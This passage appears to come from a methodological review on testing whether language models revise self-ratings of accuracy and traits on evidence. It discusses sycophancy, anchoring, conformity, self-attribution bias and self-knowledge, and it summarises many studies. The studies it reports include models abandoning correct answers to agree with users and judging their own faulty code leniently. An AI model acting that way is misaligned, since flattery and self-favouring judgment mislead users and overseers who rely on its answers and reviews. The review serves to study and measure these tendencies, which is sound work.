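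Dai and Wang found that confidence ratings distinguished right from wrong answers better on a 0-to-20 scale than on a 0-to-100 scale, relative to how well each model did on the questions. But each step on the 0-to-20 scale covers five percentage points, so a shift of two or three percentage points would often not show up. It is safest to choose one scale in advance and use it in every condition.

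### Changes in the full distribution

The most complete measure compares how likely the model is to give each possible answer before and after it sees the figures. If the model's probabilities are available, the researcher can calculate this for every rating from 0 to 100, as Valencia-Clavijo did for percentages. Dhayalkar calculated an average from the probabilities of two-digit answers, and repeated measurements reproduced it to within half a percentage point.

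*The Unsampled Truth* (2026), which studies models' answers to personality questionnaires, uses the Wasserstein distance to express the change as a single number. This is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where movement is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. If 40 percent of the probability moves from 85 to 75, the distance is 0.4 × 10, or 4 points. If it moves only from 85 to 84, the distance is 0.4 points. The total variation distance from Owusu and Feldman's experiment is 0.4 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how far the answers moved.

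The Wasserstein distance can distinguish the half-copying model from the compromising one. When shown the reliable average of 60, both models give ratings with a mean of 70, but the half-copying model's ratings are split between 60 and 80 while the compromising model's are concentrated at 70, so the distance between the two sets is 10 points. The measure can also detect a change in certainty that doesn't change the mean. Schultze and colleagues found that advice close to people's own estimates made them more confident, even when they gave it no weight in their final answer. In a language model, a similar effect might appear as a narrower set of ratings around 80, which would not show up in the weight or the slope.

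The Wasserstein distance has no direction, so it can't show whether the ratings moved toward the reference. It is also almost never exactly 0 when computed from sampled answers, because two batches of ratings from the same condition will differ a little. The researcher should subtract that difference, or at least report it.

Researchers often have to sample answers because many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities, and in models that reason first, the answer depends on reasoning that the researcher can't see in advance. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) makes this point and collects 30 answers per question from each reasoning model. It compares them with people's answers, and uses a second group of people to measure how far apart two human samples normally are. In a self-rating experiment, a second batch of asking-again runs would show how far apart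 two batches from the same model normally are.

### Separating a number's presence from its meaning

A high echo rate doesn't show why the model repeated the number. The model might repeat the digits simply because they are in the prompt, or because of how they are described there. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) separated these effects in another setting, where models write commands that make software do something, such as look up a contact. When a command fails, it usually stays in the transcript along with the error message. Gumaan measured how keeping both there changed the probability that the model would write the same command again.

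All six small models tested became more likely to repeat a command after it failed. Among four candidate commands, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. To explain this, Gumaan added a version in which a neutral note, "Call recorded.", replaced the error message. The change from no attempt to the neutral version measures the effect of the command's presence, and the change from the neutral version to the error message measures the effect of reporting the failure. In log probability, the two changes add up to the total.

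The command's presence accounted for 83 percent of the total. The error message made little difference, and in the experiment with software commands it even made repetition slightly more likely. Replacing the failed command with a short description of the failure removed 76 percent of the increase. An instruction not to repeat the command had no measurable effect.

Gumaan also checked that the neutral note was a fair comparison. The presence effect stayed large when the note was padded to the length of the error message, and when a false report of success replaced it. In another check, the transcript recorded the failure of a different command, which raised the probability of the original command much less.

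The same method could be applied to a self-rating of 60:

presence effect = log P(60 after a neutral mention of 60) − log P(60 after asking again)

meaning effect = log P(60 after a reported average of 60) − log P(60 after a neutral mention)

The neutral mention could be "Form 60" at the top of the page. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the probability of answering 60 is 1 percent when the model is simply asked again, 2 percent after the neutral mention and 12 percent after the reported average. The presence effect is log 2, or 0.69, and the meaning effect is log 6, or 1.79. The number's presence then accounts for 28 percent of the total change in log probability.

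Gumaan's other comparisons also have equivalents. Labelling the 60 as random or withdrawn would correspond to the error message. Giving an average of 75 would correspond to the different command, since it should not raise the probability of 60 as much. The researcher could also convey the value without its digits by writing that similar models "got three questions in five right". If ratings fall as far as they do after "60", the digits are not needed to produce the drop.

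The meaning effect would not measure updating alone. If the justified rating is 70, a model that answers 60 because the figure seems relevant has still moved too far. Checking other ratings helps, because copying would make only 60 more likely, while a general lowering of the ratings would also make 65 and 70 more likely.

The effect of the digits alone in current large models is uncertain. Gumaan's largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, and within each family the larger model repeated failed commands less. A straight line through the six results would reach zero effect at about 38 billion parameters. But leaving out one model at a time moves that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against using it as a prediction.

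## Separating evidence from agreement and consistency

Even when a model lowers its rating because of what a figure means, and not just because the digits are in the prompt, it may be deferring to whoever supplied the figure or trying to satisfy the person who asked, rather than weighing evidence about itself. It may also keep its second rating close to its first because both are in the same conversation. A researcher can vary each of these influences while keeping the figures the same.

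### The standing of the source

A reliable source deserves more weight, as the benchmark requires, but a label such as "expert" is only a rough guide to reliability. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, measured the effect of the expert label alone. Five models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. They then continued from the same first answer in three ways: they asked the model to reconsider, told it that another assistant disagreed, or told it that an assistant specialised in the subject disagreed. Neither assistant gave a reason.

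GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0 percent of its correct answers after the anonymous disagreement and 16.9 percent after the specialist's disagreement. With the specialist title, four of the five models changed more answers overall, while Gemini-2.0-Flash changed fewer and became more accurate. These prompts also differed in the amount of filler text, so Tang and Lin ran another test in which both assistants gave the same argument and only their descriptions differed. The title still raised the rate of reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points in three models and by 2.0 points in a pooled analysis of four newer ones.

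These specialists contradicted every answer, right or wrong, so their disagreement was not evidence of an error, even though specialists usually know more and some deference to them is reasonable. All five models in the main test lost accuracy after the specialists disagreed, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. Tang and Lin show why such losses are hard to avoid. If a model gets a share a of yes-or-no questions right, revising raises its accuracy only if it is more than a/(1 − a) times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. At 90 percent accuracy, it must be more than nine times as likely.

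A source's title can also matter when the source is a person. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that the same answers influenced models much more when the prompt attributed the answers to human experts than to friends or other models, even though the answers were uninformative on average. A self-rating might move further if the prompt attributed the average of 60 to human experts.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested titles and track records in separate experiments. They gave two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly without help. They then added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, chosen because another model found it plausible. The sentence attributed the endorsement to the user, a neutral third party, an expert, a reference work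 or several agreeing sources. In another version, the wrong answer came from a lookup tool.

The models changed their self-ratings far more often in response to credible sources than to the user, and more often in response to the user than to a neutral third party. The lookup tool was particularly influential, but most models changed their ratings nearly as much when the user reported what the tool had returned. The apparent strength of the evidence therefore mattered more than how it was delivered.

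In the track-record experiment, the source had been right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time. Models adopted its wrong answer more often as its accuracy rose. The same patterns appeared when the model had already answered and the user replied with "Are you sure?" and the claim.

Adopting a wrong answer can be the correct response to the evidence available. Suppose a question has ten options and a source, when mistaken, is equally likely to name any of the nine wrong ones. If the source is right 90 percent of the time, its claim multiplies the odds of the named option, relative to any other option, by 81. If it is right 20 percent of the time, its claim multiplies those odds by only 2.25. A model that gives its own answer a probability of 90 percent and the named option 2 percent should switch in the first case but not in the second. Shapira and colleagues therefore judge a revision by the support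 available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right.

For self-ratings, the researcher can vary the source's title and track record separately. One pair of prompts attributes the average of 60 to "a professor" or "someone", and another pair adds that this source's reports have been accurate 90 percent of the time. If the model uses the title as a clue to reliability, the title should matter less once the prompt gives the track record. If the professor still moves the rating several points further than the unnamed person with the same record, the model is probably deferring to status.

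A source's track record should affect how much the model changes its rating. In the opening example, if an inaccurate report carries no information, the justified rating is about 71 when the source is accurate 90 percent of the time and about 78 when it is accurate 20 percent of the time.

### The person asking

The person asking for the rating often supplies the figures too, so the model could be responding to the evidence or to the person. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate these by presenting the same claim in different ways. They asked models for the probability that, for example, a conversation would end in a certain way or an action was moral. The abstract version gave some evidence but nobody's opinion. The third-party version added that a named person believed the claim, and the user version replaced that name with "I".

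On this account, the shift from the abstract version to the third-party version measures how the model responds to an opinion as such, and any further shift in the user version is sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues measure both shifts in log-odds. Starting from 50 percent, an increase of 0.075 raises a probability by about 2 percentage points, and an increase of 1.163 raises it by about 26.

| Model | Effect of a third party's opinion | Extra effect when the user holds it |
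|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 |

The extra effect was statistically significant in every model, but its size varied widely. Most of GPT-4o-mini's movement was unrelated to the user, so comparing only the abstract and user versions would have greatly overstated its sycophancy. The two small Llama models responded strongly to the user but barely to the third party.

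A small extra effect can also be misleading. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to give answers more consistent with Bayes' rule, and in one version the extra effect fell from 1.163 to 0.120. But the effect of a third party's opinion rose from −0.042 to 0.657, so the model came to treat the user more like a third party partly by giving third parties' opinions more weight.

BASIL's other measure is Bayesian error. As in Pal and colleagues' diabetes experiment, the researchers used each model's own estimates to calculate what its final probability should have been. Stating the user's belief changed the typical error by between −0.03 and +0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. The error generally grew where the model had overestimated the outcome and shrank where it had underestimated it. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because raising an estimate that is already too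 high increases its error.

This measure also calculates the correct answer without the user's opinion, so it can count a justified response to that opinion as an error when the user knows something relevant. The first measure is therefore easier to apply to self-ratings, when used with a benchmark that includes the new figures.

Shapira and colleagues also found that users had more influence than neutral third parties, but they interpret sycophancy differently. They attribute it to a failure in how models ordinarily update on what they read, which gives a user's unsupported claim too much weight. To check whether models were seeking approval, they told them either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they said that the score depended only on factual correctness.

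The user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions. The models had not overlooked the instructions about the audience. They answered comprehension questions about those instructions. The researchers also had them choose between a fixed number of points and points they would earn only if the user received the reply, and report that the models used the audience information when it mattered.

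This is good evidence that the models were not tailoring their answers to an observer, but training on human approval could still have influenced those answers by leaving a habit of agreeing that persists without an observer. Telling the models that only correctness counted might also have weakened any tendency to please in both conditions.

The two accounts differ most clearly in two cases. If a model moves as far toward a stranger's baseless guess as toward the user's, BASIL finds no extra effect from the user, but Shapira and colleagues would still say the model updated too much. If the user has good information that the third party lacks, BASIL counts the extra movement toward the user's view as sycophancy, while Shapira and colleagues could call it warranted. The second case matters for self-ratings because the user may have graded the model's test.

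A self-rating experiment can combine the two designs. The prompt includes either "I think models similar to you average 60" or "Someone else thinks models similar to you average 60", and both versions add that the person has not seen any results. The prompt also states either that the user will read the answer or that only a program will. In both conditions, the program should compare the answer with the model's measured score, and the prompt should mention this, so that only the audience differs.

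Suppose that when the user will read the answer, the model's rating falls to 70 after the user's claim but only to 74 after the third party's. If both ratings are 74 when only the program will read the answer, the extra four-point drop depended on the audience. If the gap remains, the model gives the user's claims more weight even when the user won't read the answer.

A person can also express a wish without offering evidence, for example by saying "I hope you give a lower rating this time." Like a decoy, this gives the model no good reason to change its rating, so any drop larger than the one in the asking-again condition suggests deference.

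### Why a steady rating can mean stubbornness

A model that hardly changes its responses in these tests may be resisting pressure or ignoring evidence. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted claims from users and from sources described as trustworthy. The claim was false for the half of the questions that the model had initially answered correctly, and true for the half it had answered incorrectly.

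| Model | Adopted the user's claim | Adopted a credible source's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much better than Sonnet 5 when judged by the user's claims alone, but it accepted only 27 percent of the claims from credible sources. Half of those claims were true, so it accepted at most 54 percent of the true ones. Sonnet 5 accepted 98 percent of the claims from credible sources, including at least 96 percent of the false ones. Opus 5 also distinguished less between the user and the credible source, with a gap of 6 percentage points compared with Sonnet 5's 20.

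A confident model would change its answers less in response to any source, so Shapira and colleagues also looked for the same link within individual models. They added instructions that discouraged agreeing with users, and in the open models they also adjusted internal activity. These measures reduced both agreement with users and adoption of credible sources' claims, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open models). A researcher who adds "Don't just agree with me" to a self-rating prompt may therefore reduce updating as well as sycophancy.

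Sycophancy and updating on reliable sources also depend on some of the same weights, the learned numbers inside a model. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers set to zero 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers. Sycophancy fell and general performance barely changed, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. A separate search for weights that support updating on reliable sources found about a third of the same 1,000. Repeated searches for sycophancy weights overlapped more, by 70 to 85 percent, so the two behaviours share only some of their weights.

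A test for stubbornness needs evidence that should clearly change the model's self-rating, such as its marks on 200 similar questions when they are far below that rating.

### Naming the test

A model can also give the answer the experiment seems to call for. Bose tested this with a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant judges the length of lines after other people all give the same wrong answer. In Bose's version, the model answered after scripted participants gave wrong answers. The prompt presented this as either a routine group task or a replication of the Asch experiment.

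gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt described a routine task, but it conformed in 83.3 percent of the 120 trials when the prompt named the experiment. Bose gives a rate of about 37 percent for people. In some replies, the model stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer, so it had not misjudged the lines in those cases. Conformity rose from 0 to 39.2 percent when invented symbols replaced the lines. Two Llama models conformed less than 1 percent of the time in every version.

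Someone who had run only the version that named the experiment would have concluded that gpt-oss-120B is highly susceptible to group pressure. The model may instead have been reproducing a famous result or treating the name "conformity experiment" as an instruction to conform. Bose suggests testing this with a false label, such as calling the conformity task a study of anchoring, but has not yet done so.

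A self-rating prompt that mentions "a study of whether models update on evidence" could also produce the pattern the researcher hopes to find. The main prompts should describe an ordinary assessment, and a separate condition can mention the study to test whether that changes the results. Naming anchoring made little difference in Bose's anchoring experiment, so even if naming one effect distorts the results, naming another may not.

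The prompt should also leave out descriptions of the model's personality. When the prompt both named the Asch experiment and described the model as warm and cooperative, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2 percent of trials with lines.

### The first rating in the conversation

A researcher can delete a language model's first answer from the conversation and leave the model no memory of it, which is impossible with people. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, mainly with Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. The model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. In the next turn, the researchers either showed the model its answer or replaced it with "xx", and gave it advice from another model with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100 percent. The advice agreed with the first answer,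 opposed it or was blank.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 percent of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1 percent when it was visible. After opposing advice, these rates were 85.0 percent with the answer hidden and 39.2 percent with it visible. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its answer, and its confidence was on average 0.21 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. With the answer hidden, the average error was 0.001.

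The model also overreacted to contradiction. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule justified, while agreeing advice moved it 1.10 times as far. With two options, a rational model should switch answers when the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence in its first answer. The table compares this switching threshold with the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time.

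| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Should switch below | Usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Advice that is right 50 percent of the time is no better than a coin toss, so in the first row the model is following the equivalent of a decoy.

These two biases can mask each other because they push confidence in opposite directions. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence was 0.30 too low when its answer was hidden but 0.09 too high when it was visible. Similarly, a self-rating may fall from 80 to a justified 70 because a bias toward keeping the 80 happens to offset an overreaction to the 60.

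Kumaran and colleagues ran three checks on why the model kept visible answers. In an easy task about even numbers, they replaced its correct answer with a wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time and its original answer 8.8 percent of the time, so it was not simply repeating the visible answer. In the second check, they used invented cities and listed all the latitudes in the prompt. The model still changed visible answers less often than hidden ones (17.2 and 33.2 percent), so the bias did not arise just because text in the prompt outweighed knowledge from training. Finally, they told the model that the visible answer came from a different model. It then changed the answer about as often as when the answer was hidden (33.2 and 31.3 percent), which suggests that the model had favored the visible answer because it was its own.

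*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a control that separates a model's attachment to its own choice from a general pull toward any visible answer. A model rates every option in a multiple-choice question, chooses one and rates them all again. The researchers also present the other options as if the model had chosen them. A rise in ratings shared by every option when it appears as the answer is the general pull, and any extra rise for the model's real choice is attachment.

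In the main experiments, ten models judged code and other actions. Models were most lenient toward work they had just produced themselves. In a coding test, the chance that a working patch got a higher rating than a faulty one fell from 99 percent to 92 percent when the patch was in the model's previous turn instead of a user's message. Merely stating who wrote a patch usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. The results for question answering were mixed. Seven of the ten models judged essays more harshly when the essays appeared as their own, but the models had not written them.

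A model's confidence in an answer can depend on whose turn the answer appears in, even when the model did not write it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, put the same multiple-choice answers in either the model's turn or the user's. Six open models were on average 18 percentage points more confident in answers placed in their own turn. The difference was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 for Qwen3 30B. Some of it could reflect lower confidence in users' answers rather than higher confidence in the model's own.

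For self-ratings, the researcher can keep the reported average at 60 and compare three versions of the conversation. In the first, the model's initial rating of 80 stays visible. In the second, a blank replaces the number, but the turn remains so that the request is still framed as a revision. The third also has the blank, but the user adds that another model estimated this model's accuracy at 80. If the second ratings are 74, 68 and 70, respectively, then seeing an estimate of 80 from any source accounts for two points, and the model's tendency to stay close to its own rating accounts for about four more.

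Using the model's real first ratings is better than having the experimenter write them in, because Khullar and colleagues often found weaker effects for work the model had not produced. A first rating can be useful evidence if the model had information then that it no longer has, such as the results of reasoning since removed from the conversation, so the version that leaves the first rating blank is not necessarily the most accurate.

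Even when a model has seen no new figures, a higher second rating may reflect commitment to an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that the probabilities models assign to their answers track correctness, while the confidence they state in words more closely reflects their readiness to commit. The paper studied confidence in answers, but a self-rating is also a stated number, so the finding may apply to self-ratings too.

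### Combining the manipulations

The researcher can vary the source (user or third party), the audience (user or program), the first rating (visible or blank) and the average (low or high) in one experiment. This makes 16 versions of the prompt. With 20 traits and ten runs per trait for each version, the experiment takes 3,200 conversations per model.

The design is efficient because every conversation contributes to every comparison. To measure the effect of the visible rating, for example, the researcher compares 1,600 conversations with the other 1,600. If the change between the two ratings has a standard deviation of 8 points across runs, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 0.3 points, ignoring differences between traits. Testing whether the user's extra influence depends on the audience means comparing two differences, each based on half as many conversations, which raises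 the standard error to about 0.6 points. The researcher should therefore choose the size of the experiment based on this test.

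## Checking the revised rating against behaviour

To find out whether a revised self-rating is more accurate than the first, the researcher has to measure what the model does. Varying the source, the audience and the first rating can show only what moved the rating. The revised rating should predict the measured behaviour better than both the first rating and the supplied mean do. The comparison with the mean is needed because a model can become more accurate by copying a true average, without using any information about itself.

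### Measuring the behaviour

Accuracy is the easiest trait to measure, since the researcher only has to mark the model's answers to a few hundred questions. Giving in to users can also be measured, for example as the share of correct answers a model abandons when a user disagrees. Even with 200 trials, the error is about 3 points, which is too large to tell whether a rating of 70 or 72 is closer to the model's actual behaviour.

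Measuring traits such as caution in a model's behaviour requires raters. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 20 everyday requests and collected five replies to each from 25 models. 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 replies for traits such as caution and wordiness. The reliability of the average ratings each model received ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, depending on the trait. A correlation with a noisy measure is limited to roughly the square root of that measure's reliability, so even a perfect self-report would have correlated with these ratings at only about 0.55 to 0.78.

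Language models are cheaper than human raters, but they may share the rated model's assumptions about its own behaviour. For a trait Contreras calls responsiveness, self-reports correlated 0.53 with ratings by language models and only 0.18 with ratings by people. This result is suggestive at most because it comes from 25 models, but it is a good reason to include some human raters.

The main measurements should come from conversations that contain no self-ratings, because writing down a rating can change what a model does next.

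### The supplied mean as a baseline

Suppose the model that went from 80 to 70 answers 62 percent of the questions correctly. The revision reduced its error from 18 points to 8, but the supplied average of 60 was off by only 2 points, so copying the average would have been more accurate.

Beating the supplied mean shows that the revised rating contains some information about this model, but not that the model weighed that information well. If first ratings are typically off by 10 points and comparable models differ by 10, a point halfway between the first rating and the mean is typically off by only 7.1. A model that always moved halfway would beat both. The researcher can therefore add a fixed mixture of the two as another baseline, using the weighting formula or a weight fitted on other traits. Beating that baseline shows that the model varied how far it moved in a way that made its ratings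 more accurate.

### Repeating statistics and working them out

A model can report figures about itself perfectly and still be poor at working them out. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LADDER*, tested 18 models on questions from 20 academic subjects. Each model went through 50 sessions of 50 questions, and after each answer a simulated user reacted. The user was an expert in only three subjects, so the reactions were often vague or missing. The researchers then asked for the model's accuracy in each subject under different conditions: with no record of the session, with the questions and the user's reactions, or with the correct percentages supplied. They scored the estimates as follows:

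accuracy score = 1 − average of |estimated − measured|

All 18 models reproduced the supplied percentages exactly, for a score of 1.000. When they worked from the questions and reactions instead, their scores ranged from 0.414 to 0.844. For 15 of the 18 models, these estimates were less accurate than the ones made with no record.

Poor feedback explains part of this, so Yin and colleagues gave three models a record of 398 questions with every answer correctly marked. Simple counting would then score 1.000. The table compares the models' estimates with a flat profile, which uses the overall average for every subject.

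| Model | Estimate from a fully marked record | Flat profile, same record | Estimate with 30% of marks reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.989 | 0.938 | 0.715 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.995 | 0.898 | 0.760 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.835 | 0.867 | 0.886 |

The two larger models were off by about a percentage point or less. Qwen2.5-7B was off by 16.5 points on average and would have done better by giving the same number for every subject. Its score rose when the researchers reversed some of the marks, so a higher score doesn't always mean a model used its evidence better.

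The flat profile also did well with the simulated users. On 14 of the 18 models, one average of the feedback beat four statistical methods that estimated each subject separately. The separate estimates had very little data, because a session had only two or three questions per subject and the software that interpreted the reactions found a clear verdict on at most 16 percent of answers. With better interpretation rules, the single average led on 11 models. This average came from feedback on the model's own answers, not from other models' scores, but a supplied mean can also succeed by getting the overall level about right.

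To see what a flat profile misses, Yin and colleagues also measured the shape of the estimates:

domain-shape error = average of |(estimated − mean estimate) − (measured − mean measured)|

Shape error ignores overall over- or underrating and measures only how well the model knows where it is relatively strong and weak. With no record, DeepSeek-V4-Pro underrated itself by 68 points and GPT-5.5 by 6, yet their shape errors were almost identical, at 0.103 and 0.106. When the researchers pooled each model's sessions, only five of the 18 models had a lower shape error than a flat profile, which assumes the model has no relative strengths or weaknesses.

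Describing past results well doesn't guarantee good predictions either. A smaller test with six Qwen models used four questions per subject to predict accuracy on the next four. The overall average gave the best predictions for three of the six models.

### How a better average can hide a loss

A revision can make a model's ratings more accurate on average while removing what was distinctive about them. In the invented example below, a model rates its accuracy in five subjects, sees the averages of comparable models and rates itself again. The last column shows a different revision, which lowers every first rating by 16 points.

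| Subject (invented data) | Measured | First rating | Other models' average | Revised rating | First rating minus 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 65 | 80 | 75 | 76 | 64 |
| History | 80 | 95 | 70 | 72 | 79 |
| Chemistry | 70 | 85 | 60 | 62 | 69 |
| Law | 45 | 65 | 55 | 57 | 49 |
| Algebra | 40 | 55 | 40 | 42 | 39 |
| **Average error** | | 16.0 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 1.6 |
| **Shape error** | | 1.6 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 1.6 |

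The revision cuts the average error from 16 points to 8.2, but using the other models' averages as the ratings would give a slightly smaller error. The shape error rises from 1.6 to 7.8. This model is 10 points better than the other models at history and 10 points worse at biology. Its first ratings matched that 20-point difference exactly, at 25 points above the others' average in history and 5 above it in biology. In the revised ratings, the difference is only one point.

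The model could have made a better revision from the same information. Its first ratings averaged 76, and the other models' scores averaged 60. A revision based on the belief that it was probably a typical model that overrates itself by 16 points could have lowered every rating by that amount and kept the differences between ratings.

The revised ratings still correlate with measured accuracy at 0.82 because algebra is hard for every model and biology is fairly easy, so this correlation wouldn't expose the problem. The researcher should subtract the other models' average from both the rating and the measured score, and check whether the remaining differences match in direction and size.

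### Whose behaviour does a self-rating describe?

When researchers make this kind of correction with real models, little self-knowledge remains. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine behavioural tests and twelve model settings from six developers. Each test covers many conditions. In the sycophancy test, for instance, each condition is an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in that subject after a user disagreed. They then compared ways of predicting these rates. The table gives the average correlation between each method's predictions and the measured rates.

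| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, from its own measured results in other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside model, from those same results | 0.28 |
| The model, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, from those questions, about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' average answer about themselves, from those questions | 0.35 |
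| Other models' average measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but they were no more accurate when the model was asked about itself than when it was asked about AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did.

The outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, may have been better at interpreting results than some of the models it was predicting. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had six models each read every model's record, including their own, and predict the rest of that model's behaviour. The average correlation was 0.24 when models read their own record and 0.25 when they read another model's. The records were useful for prediction, but models were no better at predicting their own behaviour than another model's.

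Naming the model changed the level of the answers. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description gave rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model that revises its self-rating toward the supplied mean could therefore correct some self-flattery without gaining any self-knowledge.

A model can only show self-knowledge where its behaviour differs from that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of behaviour as

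1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was about 0.04 for accuracy across academic subjects, since models mostly find the same subjects hard. It was as high as 0.97 in tests of whether agents follow company policy. A self-rating experiment that uses only accuracy by subject would therefore give the model almost no chance to beat the supplied means.

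Once the researchers controlled for other models' behaviour, predictions from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own rates, which is some sign of a model-specific signal. This could come from reading the questions well instead of from self-knowledge. Newer and larger models did not do detectably better, but a small improvement would fall within the margin of error. In the tests with long tasks, the models saw only the opening situation, so they may have failed because the rest was hard to foresee.

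### When self-reports and behaviour agree

The choice of questions may also affect how well self-reports predict behaviour. The earlier study *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve models standard human personality questionnaires and then tested behaviours such as risk-taking and sycophancy. Only about 24 percent of the links between traits and behaviours were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable raised its agreeableness score sharply but had no detectable effect on its sycophancy.

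Human personality traits might be the wrong terms for describing language models. Contreras tested this by writing 300 questions about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The answers were highly consistent, but across the 25 models they correlated only 0.09 on average with human ratings of behaviour. Wordiness was a partial exception at 0.40, although its confidence interval included zero. The correlation for caution was −0.14, even though human raters agreed about it more than about any other trait.

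Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that the questions behind the 2025 result were too general. They asked eleven models about their attitudes and intentions for the specific task they were about to do, such as how carefully they meant to turn over cards in a gambling game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.22 for risk-taking, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.67 for honesty, which here meant well-calibrated confidence. General personality traits correlated with behaviour at 0.07 at most.

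These correlations don't contradict Contreras's, because Contreras compared different models, while Kocielnik and colleagues compared runs of the same model under different settings and instructions. A model's answers could track changes in its own behaviour without showing whether it is more cautious than other models.

More importantly for self-ratings, part of the agreement depended on the shared conversation. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations with matching settings, the correlation fell only to 0.53 for honesty but to −0.07 for sycophancy. Only two of the eleven models kept a clearly positive link overall.

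Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two explanations for agreement between self-reports and behaviour. Something stable in the model may shape both (a common cause), or the model may act in line with a statement because it is still in the context (priming within the session). For sycophancy, the agreement looks like priming, because the models described their own sycophancy fairly consistently across the two set-ups (0.59), but their sycophantic behaviour in one set-up didn't predict it in the other (−0.02).

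### Does the revision carry over?

New conversations can distinguish these explanations for a revised self-rating, but they must include some information from the old one. Otherwise the model will go back to 80 however sensibly it revised. The researcher should give the model only the report on comparable models in some conversations and only the statement "You rated your accuracy at 70" in others, then measure how often it asks for help. If the report alone changes how often it asks, the revised rating was not needed to produce the change. If only the statement has an effect, priming is the better explanation. The report with a random label should have no such effect.

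Asking the model to rate itself on another scale, such as how many of the next 200 questions it expects to answer correctly, can help rule out scale distortion, which is a change only in how the model uses the 0-to-100 scale. The model must not see its earlier ratings when it answers, because otherwise it could simply double a rating of 70 and answer 140.

A model's direct self-ratings also have to agree with its answers to short scenarios before it sees any figures, or there is no stable belief to revise. Contreras asked models about the same tendencies in both formats, with four possible responses to each scenario. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

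In **a forecast of specific answers**, the model estimates how likely it is to get each question in a set right. After a justified downward revision of its self-rating, its average estimate should fall, but the estimates needn't get better at picking out the questions it will get wrong, because an average of other models' scores contains no information about individual questions. A failure to pick them out is therefore not evidence against updating, though success would be evidence of self-knowledge.

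Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident about its chances of success, but that most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Some, but not all, became less overconfident after failures in the same conversation. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) had models write a multiple-choice question they would probably get wrong. Nearly all wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew.

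A model may forecast its own behaviour well without using self-knowledge. *Looking Inward* (2024), an early study of models trained to predict their own behaviour, found that they predicted their own sycophancy no better than other models did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other, and found that each predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did. The researcher should therefore have a second model make the same forecasts from the same information.

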